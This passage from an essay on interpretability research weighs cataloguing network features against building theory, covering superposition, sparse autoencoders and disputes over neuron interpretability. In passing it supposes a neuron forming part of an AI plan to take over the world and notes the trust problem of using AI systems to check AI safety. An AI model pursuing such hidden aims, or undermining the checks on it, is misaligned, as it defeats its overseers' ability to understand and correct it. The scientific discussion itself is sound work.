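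The philosopher Anya Plutynski argues that the choice is less stark than the two titles suggest. Like Hempel, she holds that nobody organises data without some tentative hypotheses, and she uses cancer genomics as an example. Weinberg's own career supports her view. In 1982 his laboratory was among those that found that a one-letter change in a gene can help turn a human cell cancerous. That result came from small experiments, and it is one of the main reasons anyone thought tumour genomes were worth sequencing. Robert Gatenby wanted a mathematical framework for cancer like those of physics, which neither essay offered, and thought that biologists would not find its principles until they looked in the right place.

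The founders of the sequence and structure databases began with a theory of what was worth recording, so the databases are no evidence that a science must catalogue before it can theorise. They do show that a collection can be more valuable than its original purpose. Eck wanted to solve the genetic code, Woese wanted to trace how cells came to read it, and the crystallographers who founded the Protein Data Bank wanted to share their results. None of them could have planned for microbiome research or AlphaFold. Those later uses were possible because they had recorded sequences and the positions of atoms, which stay correct when the interpretation changes. The hairballs had not proved similarly useful by 2010, although their makers also had a theory and a great deal of data. Starting with a theory of what is worth collecting improves the odds that a collection will be useful, but does not guarantee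 it.

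## Whether biology's history applies to neural networks

The argument for cataloguing first also depends on premise 5, that neural networks resemble organisms in the respects that made cataloguing necessary in biology. Olah has pointed out many similarities, but most, such as the one between weight patterns and tissues, have no bearing on the order of research. A difference matters here if it changes what researchers can know before they start describing, or how far a description of one specimen applies to others.

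### Knowing the process in advance

Before Darwin, naturalists had thousands of species but no accepted account of how species arise. People who study neural networks start with an account of how the networks arise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and colleagues, lists the four things that characterise a deep learning system: the layout of the network, the data, the loss, and the rule for updating the weights. It states that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial models, so outsiders often don't know all four, but someone at the company does.

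Gould's ranking of the mockingbirds and the taxonomists' reports of gaps between genera were valuable to Darwin as clues to an unknown process. Researchers already know that neural networks are trained by gradient descent, so they don't need a catalogue of features to discover it. This favours theory, because they can start working out the consequences of the training rule now, while a naturalist in 1750 had no rule to work from.

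Description is still useful when the underlying process is known. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) compares gradient descent to evolution, as Lindsey and colleagues do. On this view, interpretability researchers are in the position of biologists after Darwin published his theory in 1859. Natural selection explains why animals suit their surroundings, but nobody could have deduced from it alone that some barnacles have tiny males.

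The made-up neuron that detects cars shows why the training rule leaves so much open. It had weights of 3 and 2 and a bias of −4. A neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 gives the same answers for every picture in which the wheels and windows are either fully visible or absent:

| Picture | Weights 3 and 2, bias −4 | Weights 1 and 1, bias −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels only | 0 | 0 |
| Windows only | 0 | 0 |
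| Wheels and windows | 1 | 1 |
| Windows, with the wheels half hidden (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

If the training pictures are all of the first three kinds, both neurons make no errors, so gradient descent does not change either of them. Which one a training run produces depends on its random starting weights, and the two neurons respond differently to a car with half-hidden wheels. Somebody has to look at the finished network to find out which kind it contains. Rerunning the training with the same starting weights and data order would only produce the same weights again. A good theory of training might usefully predict that one solution is more common than the other, but it would not settle which one a particular network learned.

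### Looking only at the finished network

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks interpretability researchers neglect the training process, which they are lucky enough to know. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticises methods that examine only a model's final state. She quotes the evolutionary biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing in Biology Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution."

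Her main worry is that people will mistake leftover features for functional ones. A feature might have lost its original function, as the human tailbone has. It might be a side effect of training that never had a function, or it might have mattered only because a later feature had to build on it, as a complex eye builds on simple light sensing. Someone who sees only the finished network can easily invent a purpose for any of these.

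Researchers have found that language models give similar internal representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. This suggests that the models use grammar. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", the words "football" and "match" are close in the grammar and also often occur together, so a model that had only learned which words occur together might show the same pattern. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn long-range ones more easily when these are built from short phrases they already know.

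Saphra also faced this problem in her own work. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random choices in each run. The finished models fell into clusters, and a model's connections to other models predicted how it would handle unfamiliar text. The team suspected that different runs had settled in different valleys of the loss, which gradient descent cannot easily climb out of. But one cluster might simply have contained slower runs that would join the other with more training. The finished models alone could not distinguish these explanations, so the team looked at checkpoints, copies of the models saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supports the idea of separate valleys. Some other models moved to the better cluster, so slower training explains part of the pattern.

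This argument supports describing networks at more than one point in training, but it favours neither a catalogue nor a theory. Saphra proposes that anyone who analyses a finished model should repeat the analysis on several checkpoints. She accepts that causal claims also need interventions, and that simple claims, such as which neurons fire for which property, need no training history.

Dobzhansky's line, taken literally, is a poor guide to the order of research. Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood through experiments on living bodies more than two centuries before the *Origin*, without any theory of how hearts originated. Dobzhansky was defending evolution in a 1973 essay for biology teachers, when biologists already had a vast number of facts for evolution to explain.

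It is also unclear what the counterpart of evolution is. Simon and colleagues follow Saphra in giving that role to the training process, and hope that their theory of learning will do for networks what evolution did for biology. But training changes a single network, with no population or inheritance, so it is more like the growth of one animal. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, argue that to explain the success of deep learning, people should study the population of algorithms and how researchers have changed it over time. That population does have variation and inheritance, but its history would explain why researchers train networks as they do and reveal little about what is inside any one network.

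### Unlimited access

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any part of the network at any moment. They compare such researchers to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body.

Naturalists had to collect widely partly because they could not easily go back. Darwin could not return to the Galápagos to check which island each finch came from. A researcher who forgets to measure something in a network can load the file again and measure it. As long as people keep the models, this weakens the case for compiling a large catalogue before anyone has a question to answer with it. The main exception is checkpoints, which record a model partway through training. A developer who doesn't save them can recover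 them only by repeating the training, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Saphra lists a few sets of language models with published checkpoints, such as Pythia.

But full access to neural networks has not led to full understanding of them. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because the weights influence each other during training in ways that are hard to calculate, and nobody has a simple description of the data. Jonas and Kording also had complete recordings of a chip, and these did not lead to a full understanding of it.

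Access to a network's internals even makes some mistakes easier. Olah gives the example of a vision network in which one neuron detects dog heads and the layer before it has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher who expects the earlier layer to detect dogs might train a simple classifier to identify them from that layer's activity. The classifier will work well, because snouts, fur and eyes together nearly always mean a dog, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the layer already contains a dog detector. Olah uses this example to defend starting with small parts and no prior theory, since someone who looks for evidence of a plausible idea in a large network will usually find it.

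This is a strong reason to distrust purely correlational evidence but a weaker reason to postpone theory, because the same access lets researchers test their ideas by intervening. For example, Lindsey and colleagues could not have thought of swapping Texas features for California ones without the hypothesis that the model works out the state first.

### Does an entry hold for the next network?

Much of what biologists know about people comes from other animals. The Blombäcks could use other mammals to study a clotting protein because those mammals all inherited it from a common ancestor. Descent also keeps many traits together, so someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal has fur can guess that it feeds its young on milk.

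Some networks do have ancestors, since developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it further. A description of the old model then has a good chance of holding for the new one. But Saphra's classifiers were also fine-tuned, and they still handled unfamiliar text differently from one another.

Networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor, so any similar features arise because similar data and tasks led them to similar solutions. In his 2021 note, Olah compares this to convergent evolution, such as bats and dolphins separately evolving echolocation. He adds that the best-known biological cases are capabilities, whereas a recurring feature is internal, more like two species evolving the same chemical. A recurring circuit is even more specific, like the same mutation arising twice.

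Convergence is a worse basis for a catalogue than common descent. An animal that echolocates may have wings or fins. If networks develop curve detectors because their tasks require detecting curves, a researcher who finds the detectors in one network can expect them in another that must also detect curves, but has little reason to expect the rest of the two networks to match.

There is good evidence that some features recur across networks. Simon and colleagues cite studies that found similar representations in networks with different starting weights, sizes and architectures, and between networks trained on photographs of objects and networks trained on photographs of places. Image generators with different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Olah reports that every vision network he has studied has neurons that respond to fine detail on one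 side of an image patch and coarse patterns on the other. But in some of the largest networks, this type seems to be split into narrower ones, so a catalogue entry based on a small network would describe their neurons roughly correctly but treat several types as one.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between a network for images and one for text. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces in response. To compare an image network with a text network, researchers give one a set of pictures and the other the matching captions, then check whether pictures with similar representations have captions with similar representations.

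Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence is an effect of size. Several popular measures give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises with the width of the layers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture went with a random one, and recomputing the best match many times. They took the level $c$ that only about one shuffle in 20 exceeds as the new zero:

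$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

For example, if the raw score $s$ is 0.40 and shuffled captions reach 0.30, the corrected score is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with text. Under a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 under another measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Width hardly distorts this neighbour measure, because two unrelated networks of any width share about $10/1023$ of their neighbours, or 1 per cent. They concluded that more capable networks are more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart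 they place them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure ignores exact distances and looks only at small neighbourhoods. The paper introduces a measure that also ignores exact distances but covers the whole collection. This measure connects all the items with links of the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks have in common. After the same correction, more capable models still tended to share more links. The trend flattened when the measure also required linked items to be the same distance apart in both networks.

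Their stricter tests are very strict, however. They multiply each shared link by a weight that depends on its two distances, $d_1$ and $d_2$, after putting both networks on a common scale:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_1 - \ln d_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

At the middle setting, $\tau = 0.01$, a difference of 1 per cent between the distances cuts the weight to 0.37, and a difference of 10 per cent cuts it to less than 0.0001, so networks can fail this test even if they roughly agree on distances.

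Whether networks converge depends on the measure. These measures all compare whole layers, so they don't directly show whether two networks share the features and circuits a cataloguer would record. Two networks could place the same pictures near each other by using different ones. The agreement is also low. In the 2024 paper, the neighbour score between image and language networks reached only about 0.16 out of 1, which is fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. For now, a catalogue entry about one network is a reasonable guess about another, but someone has to check it. The blog post *Neural networks and the human body* proposes a shared atlas covering several models, which would make this checking easier.

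If features recur widely, both theorists and cataloguers benefit. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour common to many networks should depend only on what those networks share, and should therefore have a simpler explanation than the behaviour of any one network. Olah expects each recurring feature to give researchers a starting point for understanding future models. If most features do not recur, cataloguers would have to start again with every new model.

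### How quickly a catalogue ages

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that if features mostly do not recur, researchers must hope that the most important models "stop changing every year." Since then, the models have changed faster. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general language-model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At that pace, a team that spent a year cataloguing the leading model would finish after the lead had changed about seven times.

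Linnaeus did not face such rapid turnover, because nettles have changed little since 1753. Neural networks are soon superseded, but people may use an old one for years, and a correct catalogue entry about it stays correct as long as someone keeps the file. The entry does become less relevant to newer models, at a rate that depends on how many features recur in them. This turnover is a reason to test early which entries carry over, before anyone tries to complete a catalogue of a single model. It also favours theories of training, since most new models still learn by some form of gradient descent.

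Cataloguers could also try to work faster. Olah thinks the best way for interpretability to keep up may be to have AI systems do much of the work. He would prefer people to do it if they can, partly because using an AI system to check whether AI systems are safe raises the question of whether to trust that system.

### A made object and a mathematical one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "The Strange Science". Physicists observe nature and look for mathematics that describes it. Interpretability researchers already have the mathematics, since a network is a function they can write down from the model file, and they use observation and experiment to understand it.

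Mathematicians have also studied mathematical objects this way. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. This rule defines the primes completely, but it doesn't make obvious how common they are. In the 1790s Carl Friedrich Gauss counted the primes in published tables and guessed that near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Mathematicians did not prove until 1896 that this is right in the long run. So description can come before theory even when the underlying rule is fully known. But Gauss found his law by counting one well-chosen quantity, and a catalogue describing each prime in detail would not have helped him.

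Networks are also artificial, so researchers can make new ones to suit a question, whereas Mendel had to search for suitable plants. A researcher who suspects that a feature forms because of some pattern in the training data can remove the pattern, retrain the network, and see whether the feature still appears. Retraining takes little compute only for small networks, but it makes testing a theory easier than it was for naturalists.

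Natural history also began with things that people could see. A collector can pick up a beetle without any theory about beetles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that features are generally unseen entities that researchers have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles, rather than neurons or weights. Researchers have to decide what would count as a feature before they can collect any, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the open problems for their theory. Mendel's factors were unseen too, and he found them by proposing how they behave and testing the predictions.

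## What has come first in interpretability so far

Interpretability researchers have produced enough theories and catalogues of their own to test directly the claim that description must come before theory. They publish quickly, so the order of events is easier to establish than it is for Darwin or Harvey. But the field has no accepted general theory, so nobody can look back and ask which descriptions such a theory needed.

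### A neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues called neurons like the cat-and-car one polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They also found that one layer of the same network, InceptionV1, contains a neuron that detects cars and little else, but that this neuron connects to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. The network had separated cars from everything else and then seemed to mix them with other things again.

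Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation in the same paper. A car and a dog rarely appear in the same spot in a photograph, so later layers can usually determine from the whole set of neurons which one is there. The network can therefore use the same neurons for both and leave others free for different features. They called this superposition, and the general hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that without superposition, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, one per neuron.

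In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, tested whether a network would really do this. They trained tiny networks on invented data, so they knew every feature in advance. One network had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the five features, $h$ holds the two numbers in the middle, and $x'$ is the reconstruction. The matrix $W$ gives each feature an arrow in a plane. To store a feature, the network adds its arrow to $h$. To read it back, the network measures how far $h$ points along that arrow, adds a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero.

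When all five features were always present, the trained network kept only the two most important, with their arrows at right angles. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it kept all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

A simplified version shows why it matters that features are rare. Suppose each feature is either fully present (1) or absent (0), each arrow has a squared length of 1.447, and the constant is −0.447. If only feature A is present, its reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The arrows next to A's are 72 degrees away, so their readings are 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. The other two readings are negative and are set to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. Now suppose that A and C are both present and that B's arrow lies between theirs. The readings for A and C fall below zero, so the reconstruction contains only B, at 0.447, although B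 was absent.

If each feature is present one time in ten, two or more occur together in only about 8 per cent of inputs, so such errors matter little. That figure rises to 81 per cent if each is present half the time.

Each of the two middle numbers, viewed alone, responds to several unrelated features, like the cat-and-car neuron. This showed that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, and under what conditions, but not that it had produced the one in InceptionV1. Descriptions of just a few odd neurons and one odd circuit had prompted the theory.

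### Findings that theorists took up

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* credits interpretability researchers with three other discoveries that stimulated mathematical work.

One example is the induction head. Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads bring in information from earlier words. In 2021 Anthropic researchers described heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that these heads form abruptly, early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using its context. Several theorists then built simplified transformers to explain how gradient descent produces induction heads, and Eshaan Nichani and colleagues proved that it produces them in their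 simplified case.

The next discovery came from arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network first memorised its training examples, and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. They read the method off its weights. The network turns each number into an angle and adds angles by using the identity

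$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ sets how fast the angle turns. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is almost as good. So the network adds up the scores for about five values of $k$, and no wrong answer does well on all of them. Later in 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues proved, for a simpler network, that the solution with the widest gap between right and wrong answers uses such waves, which mathematicians call Fourier features.

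The last of the three concerns geometry. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week, and the months, as points on a circle. Theorists have traced shapes like this to correlations in the data. If the number of times two months appear near each other in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns in those counts are a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

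In each case theorists explained something that others had already observed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that this helped because much of classical theory had relied on highly simplified data, which left a gap between its predictions and real networks. Of the three findings, only the circles came from something like a catalogue. Engels and colleagues found them by searching the output of sparse autoencoders for components that belong together. Nanda and colleagues instead took apart one tiny network chosen for its simplicity, much as Mendel chose peas, and the induction head also came from studying very small transformers.

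### A catalogue built on a theory

The superposition hypothesis implies a way to look for features. If there are more features than neurons, and each is rarely active, then the right list should be long, but a few entries should be enough to describe the network's activity at any moment. A sparse autoencoder searches for such a list. It is a second, smaller network that takes the activity $x$ of a layer, turns it into a long list of components $f$, and rebuilds the activity from the list:

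$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The loss $L$ rises when the copy is poor and also when many components are active. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two, and the number of components, called the dictionary size. The idea resembles sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

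In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. A human rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how well a single hypothesis explained them. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

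In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model claimed to be the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. About two-thirds of that dictionary's features never became active in a large sample of text.

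In these projects, theory came before the catalogue. Nobody would have trained these dictionaries without the idea that features outnumber neurons, and the theory is built into the training loss. The units in a list of features depend on that theory, unlike the sequences in Dayhoff's *Atlas*.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Researchers soon found that the units changed with the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had a single feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, for letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became two in the next larger dictionary and eleven in the largest. This splitting could be harmless, as when a more detailed flora divides a genus into more species, but it is a serious problem if there is no correct level of detail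 to find.

In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues published two tests of whether a canonical set of features exists, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the first, they inserted individual features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the larger dictionary only divided things more finely, the added features shouldn't improve the reconstruction much. Some didn't, and these could replace features already in the smaller dictionary. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something.

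Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the features of another autoencoder, and it broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no dictionary size gives the one true list of features, because small dictionaries are incomplete and the features in large ones aren't basic units.

Features also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and changed only the random starting weights. When each dictionary had about 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent of them appeared in both. Hu and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2026 result, that individual features may vary from run to run while the subspaces they occupy, the sets of directions they span together, are reproducible.

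A third result, also from 2025, cast doubt on how researchers judge features. The experimenters took transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on both versions. They scored the features with a standard automated test, in which a language model describes each feature and predicts from the description where it fires. Features from the trained and random networks often got similar average scores, even though a random network hasn't learned anything.

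A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a component that fires for one word, and "fires for the word *river*" describes it clearly and accurately. The experimenters agreed that some features of trained models clearly arise from learned computation, but objected that the usual average scores cannot show how many do.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the problems that had emerged by 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" also fired on vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

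The dictionaries still have some value, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature did change the model's behaviour. But many of their entries may be more like Linnaeus's stamen classes than natural groups.

### Predicting a shape before looking

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They used computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics, to derive what the inside of a transformer should look like before they looked.

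Suppose a hidden machine has three states, A, B and C, and emits one letter at each step. It emits the letter of its current state 85 per cent of the time and each of the other letters 7.5 per cent of the time. Between letters, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. Someone who sees only the letters can't know the state, but the best possible predictor must keep track of how likely each state is. If the first letter is A, the probabilities for A, B and C are 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. If the next letter is B, they become about 36, 59 and 5 per cent.

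Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory gives the position of every point, so Shai and colleagues knew the shape in advance. They trained a small transformer on the letters alone, not the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to points in the triangle, and the fractal appeared. The pattern became sharper during training, so fitting the map did not create it. As the theory predicted, the network also represented some sequences differently even when they gave the same probabilities for the next letter, because they gave different probabilities for later letters.

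This observation would have been hard to make without the theory, because someone cataloguing what each neuron responds to would have had no reason to plot the activity in a triangle. But Shai and colleagues also relied on descriptive work. They looked for a linear map because earlier researchers had found that networks often represent things linearly.

In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues extended the theory. The best predictor updates its probabilities one letter at a time, but an attention head takes in all the earlier letters at once. They worked out how this constraint should change the pattern partway through the network, and the pattern they observed there matched their prediction well.

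These tests have used only processes whose hidden states the researchers designed themselves. Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, so nobody can yet calculate the equivalent shape for a commercial model.

Superposition has also led to a quantitative prediction. Language models make fewer errors as they grow, and the improvement follows a regular curve. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore explained this in 2025 with a version of Elhage's toy model. A language model has to fit tens of thousands of words and word fragments into a space with a few thousand dimensions, so the arrows representing them overlap. For two random arrows of length one in a space of $m$ dimensions, the square of the overlap averages $1/m$. If overlap causes most of the error, doubling the number of dimensions should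 halve the error.

The three researchers examined the output layers of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The overlaps shrank in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, and the error fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, so doubling the width cut the error to about 53 per cent of its previous value. Data from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 0.88. This part of the theory explains a curve that people had known about for years. The theory also predicts that this source of error should disappear once a model is as wide as its vocabulary, but nobody has tested this yet.

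### The V-shaped neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay dated 15 October 2026, Cammarata returned to the cat-and-car neuron, which he had helped to find before joining the interpretability company Goodfire. He had seen the grid of images that excite the neuron hundreds of times, but now he asked for the first time what single thing they might have in common. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his answer, that it is "a V-shape neuron". A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

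Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also excite the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. These cases are good evidence for his reading that the neuron detects a V shape, because we would not expect a neuron specific to cats and cars to respond to a pool table. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

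Cammarata also rejects the original reading of the circuit from car to dog neurons. The 2020 account held that the network stored the car across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit like the one that started the theory.

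His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added newer design features that help deep layers learn. He reports that he could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, this change should not have helped. A shortage should also make small networks harder to interpret than large ones. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that small networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while large networks had narrower neurons for particular cars. This evidence is weakened by his having judged for himself which neurons were interpretable.

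Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Looking only at the finished neuron would leave anyone puzzled, and it is the kind of mistake Saphra warned about.

The essay also includes audits of language models. The figures for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons, appeared in the Hindustan Times. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them poles.

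| Model | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2023) | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (2026) | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

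As thezvi points out, the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The models and methods differ. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers had a language model describe each neuron and tested how well the description predicted its firing, which is a stricter test than whether the neuron has one main job. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL use different measures. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak responses he includes and on what he counts as one thing, and he warns against treating them as precise.

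IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, that several of its examples still look polysemantic, and that it does not significantly change the big picture. He also said in Hindustan Times that knowing each neuron's meaning may not be enough, because a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

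Others were harsher. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

The worry about looseness is reasonable, because a clever person can find a common thread in almost any set of things. But some of Cammarata's threads are easy to check. One neuron fired on "pr", some base64 strings and some Bengali, and he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he got words containing "pr". Anyone can repeat those steps. He thinks another neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative, which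 is much harder to check.

A better test is whether a description predicts something new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in November on another Qwen model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote. For each input they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so a few strong activations account for most of the model's performance. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text 95 per cent of the time.

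That test is fairly easy because random passages rarely mention Colorado, so a judge needs only a rough description to spot one that does. A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic rather than at Goodfire. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron fires for two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They found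 that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is evidence against arbitrary packing, because a neuron that stood for two unrelated concepts should often add both. But critics like Nanda could still say that "adds John" describes a word, not a meaning. The disagreement is partly about what counts as one thing, which Buffon and Linnaeus had no agreed way to settle either.

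Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, his evidence does not rule out superposition elsewhere. The MIT result concerns the space in which a language model represents its whole vocabulary, where some overlap is unavoidable because there are more words than dimensions. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful there. But if he is right, much of the field was misdirected for several years by a theory based on a misreading of its founding example.

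### Alternation rather than stages

Description and theory overlap in this record. The paper that described a few odd neurons also proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain them, and the hypothesis led to a toy model and then to catalogues of millions of features. Because of problems with those catalogues, some researchers returned to studying neurons. Meanwhile, Shai and colleagues predicted structure inside a network from a theory that didn't draw on any catalogue of features.

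A defender of the stage claim could reply that the whole period still belongs to the descriptive stage, because none of these theories is a general theory. Nobody can refute this until a general theory arrives. Even if it is true, it gives little support to the advice that cataloguers should leave theory for later, since the field's largest catalogues exist only because someone had already theorised. The successes also come from a small and favourable sample. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists findings that led to mathematics and does not count those that led nowhere.

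More description of the same kind before theorising would probably not have helped Cammarata. In his essay, he already had the grid of images and had looked at it hundreds of times, but he needed a different question. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, and now thinks of them "more as control flow", meaning that a neuron lets some things through and keeps others out. Someone who adopts that view would have to go back to the networks and rewrite many existing catalogue entries.

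## How interpretability research could be ordered

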